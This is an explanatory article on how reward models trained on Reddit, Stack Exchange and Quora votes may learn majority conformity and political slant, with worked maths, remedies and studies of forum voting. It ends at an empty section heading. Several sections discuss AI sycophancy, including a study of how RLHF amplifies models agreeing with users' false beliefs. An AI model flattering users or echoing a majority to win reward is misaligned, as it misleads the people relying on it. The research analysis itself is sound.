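# Majority-view conformity and ideological slant in reward models trained on community votes

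## How forum votes become a training signal

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how good the response is. Some research papers call it a preference model. Developers use the number to select the outputs of a language model, the kind of system that writes a chatbot's replies, or to train the language model itself. Building a reward model takes many examples of people preferring one response to another. Public discussion sites have many such examples because their readers vote answers up or down. A vote-trained reward model gets its training labels from these votes rather than from hired raters or an AI judge.

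An upvote can mean that an answer is accurate and clear, that the voter agrees with it, or that the voter found it funny. The difference hardly matters for a question about sorting a list in Python, but it might matter a good deal for one about rent control, where a model trained on the votes could learn to treat the voters' prevailing view as a mark of quality. How likely that is depends first on how the voting works.

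### Voting on Reddit, Stack Exchange and Quora

Reddit is a collection of discussion boards, called subreddits, each with its own topic and regulars. According to *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), any logged-in user may vote once on a post or comment, up or down, and the displayed score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes. This score is also called net votes or, among Reddit users, karma. By default, the comments with the highest scores appear first, according to *What Is Reddit?*, but readers can choose another order, such as "controversial", which brings up items with many upvotes and many downvotes.

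Reddit used to show a post's upvotes and downvotes separately, but the counts were unreliable because administrators altered them to frustrate spammers, a practice known as vote fuzzing. Administrators later replaced both counts with a "% like it" figure, as The Daily Dot reported in *Why Reddit users hate the site's new voting system*.

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, the best known of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers. Stack Overflow historically required 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote (Stack Overflow, 2025), and users earn reputation largely from other people's upvotes on their posts. Earlier voters therefore helped determine who could vote later. Casting a downvote also lowered the voter's own reputation by one point, and Stack Overflow's *Important Reputation Rule Changes* (2010) states that this penalty was meant to discourage downvoting.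 A mildly bad answer may therefore have a higher score than its readers' opinion of it would suggest.

In 2025 the company loosened these rules and gave newcomers "free votes" they could use before earning the points. Stack Overflow's *Community Products roadmap update, November 2025* (2025) argued that the rules had once been practical against spam but were now keeping new members from contributing. The company also opened opinion-based questions to all users as an experiment on 19 February 2026 (Stack Overflow, 2026), having previously closed questions that were subjective or had no single accepted solution. Votes from before that date mostly concern questions with something like a right answer, so a dataset gathered later could contain many more questions about advice and taste.

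Quora covers general topics and lets users follow one another. *Wisdom in the Social Crowd* (Wang, Gill and colleagues, 2013) compares it with Stack Overflow, using about 437,000 Quora questions collected in 2012. Quora showed who had upvoted an answer but hid the downvotes, which it used only to order the answers. Stack Overflow kept all voters anonymous and showed the vote total. On Quora, a new answer also appears in the feeds of its author's followers, so the first people to see it may already like the author.

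Quora orders answers with its own formula, and the order affects which answers people read. *Digital Rhetoric in Collaborative Knowledge-Making* reported that the site's mobile app at the time displayed only the first answer until the reader tapped again. A Quora engineering manager told QCon SF (2017), a software conference, that joke answers get a lot of upvotes and that a good answer written late is unlikely ever to reach the top. Because of these doubts about votes as a measure of quality, Quora had turned to machine learning to judge answers.

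On all three sites, the public score omits the split between upvotes and downvotes and the number of readers. A score of 10 may come from twelve upvotes and two downvotes, meaning nearly everyone who voted was pleased, or from sixty upvotes and fifty downvotes, meaning voters were almost evenly divided. Stack Exchange sites show the split only to users with enough reputation. Ten upvotes from fifty readers also look the same as ten upvotes from five thousand. In the 2012 data, about 40% of answers on both Quora and Stack Overflow had no votes, which may mean only that few people scrolled down far enough to see them.

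### From a thread to a score

In an invented example, a user of a city forum where most members rent their homes asks whether a rent cap would help people stay in the city. Answer A supports the cap and explains how it would protect current tenants. It gets 60 upvotes and 18 downvotes, or 42 net votes. Answer B, which is just as clear and well sourced, opposes the cap because it might discourage building. It gets 45 upvotes and 38 downvotes, or 7 net votes.

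The next step is to make a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt, one labelled better than the other. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which trained reward models on forum votes, took two responses at random from the same thread, provided that their net votes differed, and labelled the one with more net votes as preferred. Under that rule, the pair reduces the thread's 161 votes to the fact that A scored higher than B, and the label would be the same if the scores had been 8 and 7. Developers can select pairs by the size of the gap, but even a wide gap doesn't show why people voted as they did.

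The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a number instead of the next word. Write r(A) for the number it gives to answer A, and r(B) for the number it gives to B. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, now called the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between the two into a probability:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

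When responses A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding five points to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

Training then reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the label. For a pair in which A is the preferred answer, the loss is −log P(A over B), and the developers minimise its average over the whole dataset. Suppose the untrained model scores A at 0.4 and B at 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so P(A over B) is about 0.31 and the loss is about 1.17. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise r(A) and lower r(B). If the two scores swap, the probability rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37. The size of each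 adjustment is proportional to 1 − P(A over B), so a pair the model predicts badly changes it more than one it already predicts well.

The formula doesn't refer to rents or reasons, so over many pairs the model comes to rely on whatever features of a text help predict which response got more votes. These may include correctness, length, tone or a worked example. If answers in favour of rent caps regularly outscore equally good answers against them, the position an answer takes also helps predict votes, and using it lowers the loss. A regular pattern across thousands of threads could have a noticeable effect on the model, while a single thread would have almost none.

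Developers use the finished reward model in two ways. The simpler is best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the system outputs the highest-scoring response. For example, a language model might write four equally good responses to a new question about rents. If the two that favour a cap score 1.4 and 1.1, and the two that oppose it score 0.6 and 0.3, the user sees only the response that scored 1.4.

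The other use is reinforcement learning, in which the scores change the language model itself, called the policy model. In the version that Wang and colleagues use for WorldPM, the policy model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the training procedure compares each response's score with the group's average. The four drafts above average 0.85. Subtracting that average from each score and dividing by the scores' spread (a standard deviation of about 0.43) gives the best draft roughly +1.3 and the worst roughly −1.3. The procedure then makes text like the best draft more probable and text like the worst less probable. A penalty keeps the policy model close to its starting point. This penalty grows with the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the original ones.

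If the reward model's scores favor an opinion, best-of-N selection applies that slant only while the reward model is in use, because it doesn't change the language model's weights. Reinforcement learning does change them, so the slant remains after the developer removes the reward model.

### Bystanders, hired raters and chat users

Votes appeal to developers because they are plentiful and cost nothing to annotate. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) noted that high-quality human feedback may be expensive and that small datasets can limit preference models. They therefore trained first on large public sources, including Stack Exchange and Reddit, and then on a smaller set of more specific human preferences. WorldPM drew about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange, while the three human-preference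 datasets that the same team used for later fine-tuning had 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 samples. Stack Overflow has also periodically released its data to the public, and the 2012 release alone contained 6.86 million answers.

Forum votes differ from the judgements that developers pay for. A forum voter judges answers to someone else's question, has no instructions about what to reward, and may have read only one of the two answers that later form a pair. Voters also choose which threads to open and whether to vote, so most of the people who judge an answer about rent caps already care about the subject.

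Hired raters judge the responses a developer assigns them and follow its instructions. Askell and colleagues showed people two responses side by side and typically asked them to pick "the most helpful and honest response". Raters' own opinions can still influence their choices, as can the opinions of whoever wrote the guidelines, but raters at least have a stated standard and read both responses.

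Chat users rate replies to their own questions. Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare responses from different AI models, collects judgements of this kind. These users know best whether a reply met their need, but they also have the most reason to enjoy being told they were right.

On Stack Overflow, the person who asked a question may mark one answer as accepted, so the asker's judgement can be compared with other users' votes. The two usually agree. In the 2012 data, only 7% of accepted answers had fewer votes than the average answer to the same question, and Wang and colleagues concluded that votes were very effective at identifying the best answers. This is somewhat reassuring for programming questions, but askers can see the votes before choosing, so the two judgements aren't independent. The evidence from Quora is weaker still, because the "best" answer there was simply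 the one ranked first by Quora's formula, which uses votes. Stack Overflow voters sometimes disagree with the asker, and the site awards a "Populist" badge to users whose answer gets more than twice the score of an accepted answer that scored above 10. In February 2026, 21 people earned it. Some of their answers replaced outdated solutions, so the majority may well be right when it disagrees with the asker.

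### Majority conformity, user sycophancy and political lean

A reward model that favours certain opinions may do so in several ways. Suppose, for example, that the person asking the rent question adds, "I think a cap would be a mistake."

Majority conformity means preferring a response because it matches a community's prevailing view, whatever the person asking thinks. A model trained on the tenants' forum would show it by scoring "A cap is the right policy, and the city should adopt it" above an equally good reply opposing the cap.

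User sycophancy means preferring a response because it agrees with or flatters the person asking. Here it would favour "You're right, a cap would be a mistake," while majority-view conformity would favour the opposite reply. If the user supported the cap, both tendencies would favour the same reply, and an observer could not tell which was at work. Researchers can separate them by varying the user's stated opinion and the community's majority view independently.

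A reward model has a political lean if it systematically scores left-leaning statements differently from right-leaning statements on the same topic. A model with a left lean would score "Rent caps protect families from losing their homes" above "Rent caps punish owners and discourage building", and would favour the left-leaning statement on most other topics too. A single pair is weak evidence, because one statement may just be better written.

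Majority conformity and political lean can occur separately. A forum of landlords could teach a model to conform in the opposite political direction, and a forum of programmers could teach it to favour the locally popular web framework without any political lean. A reward model can also lean left or right without being trained on forum votes, because the lean might come from hired raters or from the text used to train the underlying language model. Finding a lean in a reward model is therefore not enough to show that votes caused it.

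Preferring the majority's answer is not always a fault. When most voters on a mathematics site favour one proof, the most likely explanation is that the proof is correct, and a reward model that learns to score it highly has learned something useful. Askell and colleagues list "the popularity of a StackExchange answer" and the quality of a summary as examples of rankings that a model can learn. Votes measure popularity, but developers hope to use them to learn about quality. A reward model trained on votes may also learn the community's opinions. If it does, its scores for two equally accurate and equally well-written responses would still depend on which side the voters were on.

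## What theory predicts when a community is divided

Simple arithmetic shows how training on votes from a divided forum could make a reward model favor one side. The first three models below are illustrations with invented numbers. They simplify how real voters behave, but they show which facts about a forum would matter.

### How a modest majority becomes a near-certain label

Suppose a thread contains two equally good comments, one defending view A and the other view B. A share p of the voters holds view A. Every voter upvotes the comment they agree with and downvotes the other, regardless of quality.

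If each label came from a single voter and p were 0.6, A would win 60% of the labels. The Bradley-Terry model fits such labels best when it predicts that A wins with probability 0.6, which requires r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.4. The reward model would favour A, but the size of the gap would accurately reflect how divided the voters were.

Forum datasets usually give the label to whichever comment has more net votes. In a thread with nine voters, A gets the label whenever at least five of them hold view A. By the binomial formula, the chance of that is about 73%, so the gap rises to ln(0.733/0.267), or about 1.0. With 100 voters, A wins 97.3% of the time, B wins 1.7%, and the remaining 1% are ties, which yield no preference pair. A therefore wins about 98% of the pairs, and the gap is about 4.1.

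The voters' opinions are the same in all three cases, but chance matters less as the number of voters grows. The share of A supporters among those who vote typically differs from 60% by about 16 percentage points with nine voters and about 5 points with 100. A majority for B therefore arises by chance quite often with nine voters but rarely with 100. Since the label records only which side won, labels from large threads reflect almost nothing of the 40% who disagreed. Even a 51% majority would win about 98% of the labels if each thread had 10,000 voters.

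Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, studied this kind of loss in a general theoretical model. In that model, keeping every labeller's answer can make it easier to train a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match the real frequencies. But methods that use every label learn faster only if they can represent how the labels arose. Methods that use aggregated labels learn more slowly but are more robust.

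### When quality outweighs agreement

Most voters presumably care somewhat about quality. Let λ be the share of votes based on agreement, with the rest based on quality. Suppose the comment supporting the majority view, A, is bad and the comment supporting B is good.

Only agreement voters who hold view A favour the bad comment, and they make up a share λp of all voters. In a large thread, the good dissenting comment wins if λp is below one half, that is, if λ < 1/(2p). This limit on λ is about 0.83 when 60% of the community holds view A, 0.625 when 80% do, and 0.5 when everyone does. So a good dissenting comment can beat a bad orthodox one even in a unanimous community, provided that most votes follow quality.

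Aggregating votes helps the good dissenting comment in this case. If p is 0.8 and λ is 0.5, 60% of voters favour that comment, and with 100 voters it wins about 98% of the labels. Aggregation increases the advantage of whichever side has more votes, which may well be the side with the better argument.

When both comments are equally good, however, even a small share of agreement voters can strongly favor the majority's choice. Take a thread with 1,000 voters, a 60% majority for A and a λ of 0.1. If the 900 or so quality voters upvote both comments, their votes cancel, and the 100 or so agreement voters decide the label. A wins about 98% of the time, just as it did when every vote followed agreement. If the quality voters each pick one comment at random, their votes partly mask the majority's influence, and A wins about 74% of the time.

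A small λ might therefore barely reduce a reward model's accuracy in separating good answers from bad ones, yet still make it score good answers higher when they take the majority's side. Comparisons between good answers could be common in best-of-N selection, because drafts by one language model may be closer in quality than comments by different people.

### Pooling communities that disagree

Developers usually train on many communities at once. Suppose a tenants' forum where 60% of voters support rent caps supplies three quarters of the pairs on that topic, and a landlords' forum where 60% oppose them supplies the rest. If every thread has 100 voters who vote purely on agreement, about 98% of each forum's labels will favour the answer that matches its majority view.

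What the reward model learns depends on whether it can tell the forums apart. The table gives the score of the answer supporting a cap minus the score of the answer opposing it.

| What the prompt reveals | Gap on tenants' prompts | Gap on landlords' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the forum | +1.05 | +1.05 |
| The forum's name | +4.1 | −4.1 |
| Wording that identifies the forum with 95% confidence | +2.7 | −2.7 |

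Without any clue about which forum a question comes from, the model learns the average of the labels, so it favors the larger forum's preferences and gives landlords the tenants' answer. If the forums were equal in size, their preferences would cancel out, and a test with neutrally worded questions would find no slant. Size here means the number of pairs, not the number of members. A thread with 10 comments can yield 45 pairs and one with 40 can yield 780, so a talkative community may count for far more than its membership would suggest unless developers limit the pairs taken from each thread.

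If the reward model is given the forum's name, it learns each forum's view separately. Removing the name may change little, because a post that says "my tenant is three weeks late" probably reveals which forum it came from. The model would then favour the landlords' view when a landlord asks and the tenants' view when a tenant asks. This could look like user sycophancy, even though the model had learned what each community upvotes rather than to flatter the person asking.

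Reward models can use such clues. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained models on a dataset in which some labels rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness. The two kinds of label came with different kinds of prompt, and the models learned to apply the standard that matched the prompt. The researchers wanted to study a reward model without this information, so they had to
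 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite standard, using GPT-3.5 as the judge. The labels did not come from forum votes, but a forum's topics and vocabulary could provide similar clues.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. In the first model the hidden context is each voter's opinion, and in the third it is the forum. They proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model averages over hidden context and ranks answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule scores each answer by its average probability of being preferred to the other available answers.

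The proof assumes unlimited data, comparison pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer. Forum data meet none of these conditions exactly, since pairs come from within a thread and the reward model has to generalise from one text to another. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 survey, cites Dai and Fleisig's related objection that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an enormous range of related texts.

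The Borda winner can differ from the majority's favourite. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two. But all five people prefer red to green, so red gets seven pairwise wins to blue's six, and the reward model scores red highest.

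Net votes can also favour a compromise over the majority's favourite answer. If 60 of 100 voters upvote an answer supporting a rent cap and 40 downvote it, it gets 20 net votes. A more cautious answer, which says that caps help current tenants but may reduce building, might get 90 upvotes and 10 downvotes, for 80 net votes. A model trained on these votes would learn to prefer the cautious answer. Theory therefore predicts majority conformity more clearly when every answer in a thread takes a side than when one offers an acceptable compromise.

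*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows that reward learning can contradict the majority's choice between two answers even when the dataset compares every pair equally often. But *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result that the method does follow pairwise majorities, assuming a single evaluator labels each comparison. Whether a reward model follows the majority therefore depends on both how developers collect the labels and which formula they fit to them.

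Votes also don't show how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to give such information lower scores, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but deprives the minority of information it badly needs.

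No method that uses only comparisons can always identify which answer is better on average, however much data it has. Suppose an answer is worth 3 points to half the population and −1 to the other half, while the alternative is worth 0 to everyone. The answer's average value is 1, so it is better than the alternative. If it were instead worth 1 point to one half and −3 to the other, its average value would be −1, and the alternative would be better. The answer wins half of all comparisons in both cases, so the labels do not distinguish between them.

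The reward model still ranks answers by their average value if the hidden context acts like random noise, with the same distribution for every answer and independent from one answer to the next. A voter's bad mood might work like this, but an opinion of rent caps doesn't, because it raises the value of one answer and lowers that of its opposite.

### How optimisation enlarges the gap

So far the slant exists only in the reward model's scores. Using those scores can enlarge it.

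Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), consider a reward model that correctly records a 51% to 49% preference. If training only maximises the reward, the policy model learns to give the majority's answer every time, because that answer scores slightly higher. They call the near-total loss of a minority preference "preference collapse".

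With the usual KL penalty, and if training reaches the best possible solution, the result follows a simple rule:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^(gap/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If a language model starts out equally likely to write either answer and the reward gap is the 0.4 learned from single voters, then with β = 1 it writes A 60% of the time, which matches the voters. With β = 0.1, one of the values Xiao and colleagues tested, the odds of A become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model writes A 98% of the time. A weak penalty can nearly eliminate the minority view even when the labels preserved it. With the gap of 4.1 learned from 100-voter threads, the split is already 98 to 2 at β = 1.

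The result also depends on the language model's starting odds. If the model already favoured B by 70 to 30, the 0.4 gap with β = 1 would leave A at only 39%, despite its 60% support among voters. If the model never wrote B, no reward could make it do so. Xiao and colleagues stress this second source of distortion because it remains even when the reward model is perfect. In their experiments with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the starting model often gave one of two sampled responses nearly all the probability, while the reward model was much less lopsided. They suspect that differences in length were partly responsible, since longer texts are generally less probable. The experiments show a mechanism that could suppress minority opinions, but they did not measure opinions.

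Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, chosen so that the policy model's probabilities match the reward model's preferences. The pure version made OPT-1.3B produce badly degraded text, so they applied the term only to responses to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability. Their measure of mismatch between the policy model and the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But a policy model that perfectly matched a reward model trained on 100-voter threads would still split 98 to 2, because turning the votes into labels had already discarded the original 60 to 40 split.

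*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a more general condition for when training makes a behaviour more common. Under light optimisation, a behaviour becomes more common if responses that show it score higher on average than responses that don't. Under heavier optimisation, the highest scores count for more, so a few very high-scoring responses can reverse the direction of the change. The change is larger when the starting model is about equally likely to show the behaviour or not, and it disappears when the starting model always or never shows it.

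The condition has been applied to agreement with a user's false belief, but the mathematics covers any measurable behaviour, so it would also cover agreement with the forum's majority. A similar condition holds for best-of-N selection, where only the order of the scores matters. If half of a language model's drafts favour a rent cap and all of those score even slightly above the rest, the highest-scoring of four drafts will favour a cap 15 times out of 16.

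Shapira and colleagues then trace the higher scores back to the labels, using the pairs in which only one response shows the behaviour. For each pair, they take the log-odds that people prefer the response with the behaviour, and then they average across pairs. This average can be negative even when the behaviour wins most comparisons. If it wins with probability 60% in nine pairs out of ten and with probability 2% in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative. A forum that mildly favours its own side but heavily downvotes a few terrible comments from that side might therefore produce no slant in the average score. This result assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the preferences exactly. When the fit is imperfect, the tilt in the labels has to exceed the error.

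To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues had a language model write 128 responses to each prompt, 64 agreeing with a user's mistake and 64 correcting it. They then scored the responses with public reward models. For roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as predicted. This is good evidence for the amplification step, but because the test covered user sycophancy about factual questions, it provides little evidence on whether forum votes produce the initial tilt.

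Shapira and colleagues suggest that one cause of sycophancy may be self-agreement, raters' tendency to favour responses that match their own beliefs. They conjecture that it contributes most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses. Forum voters mostly judge answers to other people's questions, so self-agreement among them would lead to majority conformity. It would favour the asker only when the asker shared the majority's view.

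### Keeping the size of the vote

Much of the distortion arises when votes are reduced to a winner and a loser, so one remedy is to keep more of the vote count. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) contrasts hard labels, which name a single winner, with soft labels, which record a distribution and can preserve legitimate disagreement. With a soft label of 0.6, the training loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.6, so the score gap settles at 0.4. With a hard label, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap grows.

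Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, apply this idea to forum votes. If the two comments have v₁ and v₂ votes, the target probability that the first is better is

(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

where c, which they set to 1, pulls small counts towards one half. One of their examples is a Reddit thread about cutting the sugar in recipes. A comment defending the sugar scored 101, two comments from people who cut it scored 15 and 14, and a fourth scored 9. The formula gives 0.91 for the pair 101 to 9 and 0.516 for 15 to 14, whereas a hard label would treat both wins as certain.

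In the first model, 60 votes against 40 would give a target of 61/102, or about 0.6, and the score gap would return to 0.4. But that calculation needs the number of people who favoured each comment. Cho and colleagues had only Reddit's scores, which are net votes plus one, and used them as if they were vote counts. The dissenting comment in the first model would have −20 net votes, and the formula would not give a valid probability. Positive scores can also give a misleading target. In the example with the cautious answer on rent caps, the two answers had 80 and 20 net votes. Their Reddit scores would be 81 and 21, so the target would be 82/104, or about 0.79, even though 60 of the 100 voters had upvoted the losing answer.

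Cho and colleagues tested the method mainly with direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's responses to prompts from the Reddit dataset with those of the same model before preference training. For LLaMA 7B, the win rate rose from 42.1% with ordinary labels to 51.8% with vote-based targets. For Pythia 2.8B, it rose only from 52.9% to 53.4%, well within the margin of error. The method's effect on majority conformity is unknown because these tests measured general response quality, not whether the models still expressed minority opinions.

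The idea is better suited to datasets in which several people label the same pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains groups of reward models on the fraction of annotators who preferred each response, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also converts annotators' splits into soft labels. Soft labels don't always help. In one experiment in *ResponseRank* (2025), a reward model trained on them scored 0.4 percentage points lower on RewardBench, a standard test, than one trained the ordinary way, though a difference that small could easily be chance.

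Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model output a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests hidden context. In one version of their method, the text could explain a 0.89 share of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 0.77 for harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 when they mixed the two. The method could probably detect that a dataset pooled tenants with landlords. It would have more trouble with a single large forum, where 98% of the labels agree and a 60% majority looks like a consensus.

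### Why votes alone cannot reveal λ

All of these predictions depend on λ, the share of votes that follow agreement. Theory doesn't give its value, and nobody can infer it from the votes. Suppose comments for view A win 60% of single-voter comparisons with comments for view B. Every vote could follow agreement, with 60% of voters holding view A. The result would be the same if half the votes followed agreement and 70% of voters held view A, or if a quarter did and 90% held it, with the remaining votes split evenly. Or λ could be zero, and the comments for A could be a little better.

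If the last of these explanations is right, the reward model has learned something about quality, but if the first is right, what it has learned reflects only who was on the forum. Distinguishing the explanations requires information beyond the vote count, such as an independent judgement of each comment's quality or a record of what the voters already believed.

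## What observational studies of forum voting show

Researchers who study real forums can't see why anyone voted, but they can collect some of the information that vote counts leave out. Some have worked out which political side a commenter is on, or whether a comment agreed with the verdict its thread was heading towards. Others have asked forum members what they think, or checked whether answers were correct. None of the studies below measured both the quality of a comment and the opinions of its voters, so λ, the share of votes that follow agreement, can't be estimated from any of them. They do indicate roughly how large the effect could be and what else might explain it.

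### Scores on political forums

De Francisci Morales, Monti and Starnini (2021), in *No Echo in the Chambers of Political Interactions on Reddit*, studied r/politics, the largest political subreddit, during the 2016 US election. They identified supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton by their activity in subreddits dedicated to each candidate. Of these, 27,012 Trump supporters and 4,206 Clinton supporters had also written on r/politics. The Clinton supporters' comments had much higher scores on average, although the Trump supporters in the sample outnumbered them by more than six to one.

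Voters who reward agreement would produce this pattern on a mostly liberal forum. But the study compared groups of users without matching their comments on topic, quality or tone. On an automated sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Clinton supporters' replies to one another were slightly more positive on average (0.0575) than Trump supporters' replies to one another (0.0126). Within the sample, 72% of Clinton supporters' replies went to Trump supporters. Threads on r/politics could therefore yield many preference pairs with a comment from each side, and a reward model would learn a political slant mostly from such pairs.

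Past scores also contain some information about a user's politics, but they add little to what the user's choice of forums already reveals. In *Roots of Trumpism*, Massachs, Monti and colleagues (2020) used the average scores that 44,924 politically active users had received in various subreddits in 2012 to predict which of them would be active in r/The_Donald, the main pro-Trump forum, four years later. Their best model using only these scores reached an F1 score of 33.7%, against 15.2% for random guessing. (F1 combines the share of predicted participants who did participate with the share of actual participants the model found.) A list of the subreddits each user had joined worked about as well, at 34.8%, and adding the scores to that list raised the result only to 35.3%.

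Efstratiou (2024), in *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards*, compared more similar users, drawing on 48.2 million comments from four political subreddits. Efstratiou tested whether members who also take part in r/changemyview earn fewer votes in their home subreddit. On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, so its participants have chosen to meet opposing views. Each participant was matched with a non-participant from the same home subreddit who was similar in how much they commented, what share of their comments was in the home subreddit, how many political subreddits they used and when they first commented.

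The table gives the average score per comment for each group. The last column compares the news sites the groups linked to, scored from −2 (very left) to 2 (very right), and shows how far r/changemyview participants leaned away from their subreddit's side.

| Home subreddit | r/changemyview participants | Matched users | Reported gap | Difference in lean of news links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald | 6.54 | 7.54 | 14.20% | 0.35 |
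| r/Conservative | 9.38 | 9.62 | 2.53% | 0.26 |
| r/SandersForPresident | 8.42 | 10.21 | 19.22% | 0.05 |
| r/ChapoTrapHouse | 12.25 | 13.29 | 8.14% | 0.05 |

The reported gaps appear to be percentages of the average of the two groups' scores. The largest gap is 17.5% of the matched users' score. The difference in r/Conservative was significant in some of Efstratiou's tests but not in others.

These effects are very small by the usual statistical standards. The ranks that Efstratiou reports imply that a randomly chosen matched user had a higher average score than a randomly chosen r/changemyview participant about 51% of the time in r/Conservative and 54% of the time in r/ChapoTrapHouse, with the other two forums in between. The averages in the table differ more because the matched users wrote more of the few extremely popular comments. A preference pair records only which comment won, so these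 percentages are probably a better guide than the averages to what a reward model would learn. Labels that split 54 to 46 would produce a gap of about 0.16 in the reward model's scores, compared with 0.4 for labels that split 60 to 40.

It is also doubtful that the gap reflects disagreement. The study compares groups of users rather than dissenting and orthodox comments, and a conservative who enjoys arguing on r/changemyview may still hold orthodox views for their own partisan forum. If voters were penalising dissent, the vote gap should be largest where the two groups' politics differ most. Instead, it was largest in r/SandersForPresident, where both groups linked to almost equally left-leaning news. Four forums are too few to rule out disagreement as the cause, but the groups also differed in other ways that could explain the gap. The r/changemyview participants wrote longer and more difficult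 comments, sounded less confident and were generally less hostile, and voters in partisan forums might reward confidence and hostility for their own sake.

However, the study could understate the penalty for open dissent, because Efstratiou counted a subreddit as someone's home only if their overall score there was above 1. This rule excludes people whose comments the community had mostly voted down. Efstratiou also cites research on users who eventually left a forum devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory. Their dissenting comments received lower net scores in the period before they left. That research is closer to a direct test, although a conspiracy forum is not typical.

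### When r/AmItheAsshole rewards dissent

On r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask who was in the wrong. Commenters who reply directly to the post must include exactly one verdict, according to *Structure and dynamics of growing networks of Reddit threads* (2024). The choices are "you're the asshole", "not the asshole", "everyone sucks here", "no assholes here" and "not enough info". After 18 hours, the verdict in the highest-scoring comment becomes the official one. An upvote therefore helps decide the outcome, which makes agreement a legitimate reason to upvote. The forum's rules reserve downvotes for off-topic comments.

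These labels let a researcher tell agreement from dissent without interpreting the text. Researchers now also use them to test whether language models flatter their users. Mellody, in *Whether groups value agreement or dissent depends on the strength of consensus*, analysed 6.8 million comments from 2022 on posts that ended with one of the first two verdicts. For each comment, Mellody recorded whether it matched the verdict that was leading at the time and how strong the consensus was. Consensus strength was the leading verdict's score-weighted share of the comments multiplied by the logarithm of the number of comments so far. The analysis compared comments on the same post and controlled for length, timing and the commenter's record.

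| Strength of consensus | Average score of dissenting comments, compared with agreeing ones |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below average | 9% lower |
| One below | 21% higher |
| Average | 30% higher |
| One above | 13% higher |
| Two above | 22% lower |

Mellody's explanation is that a group first wants to form a view, then to hear objections to it, and finally to settle the matter. Dissent did better than agreement over most of the range of consensus. The penalty for dissent at the top of that range applies only to enormous threads, because on this measure a consensus two standard deviations above average needs thousands of earlier comments, even if they are unanimous. A simple model in which a fixed share of voters always upvote their own side does not predict these results.

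Mellody's analysis may overstate how well dissent was rewarded, because it excludes every comment with a score of 0 or lower. Mellody removed these comments because the rules reserve downvotes for irrelevant ones, but if some voters also downvote verdicts they dislike, the analysis left out the lowest-scoring dissent. The measure of consensus also tracks thread size almost exactly (its correlation with the logged number of comments is 0.993). When Mellody measured consensus using only the leading verdict's share, dissent did better in closely divided threads and agreement did better in lopsided ones.

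"Dissent" here also means disagreeing with the comments posted so far, so someone who contradicts the first dozen commenters may collect votes by saying what most later readers think. Mellody's second test, which covers the 150 minutes before and after the original poster first joins the discussion, has a similar problem. Dissenting comments did far worse than agreeing ones before that moment (average log scores of 0.74 and 1.51) and about equally well afterwards (1.48 and 1.44). Mellody treats the poster's comment as strengthening the consensus, but it may equally have added facts that changed who seemed to be in the wrong.

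Only 3.7% of the comments dissented. If every thread had that share, about 7% of randomly drawn pairs would contain one dissenting and one agreeing comment. A reward model would therefore train mostly on pairs in which both comments reached the same verdict and something else decided the votes.

### Dissent that members never post

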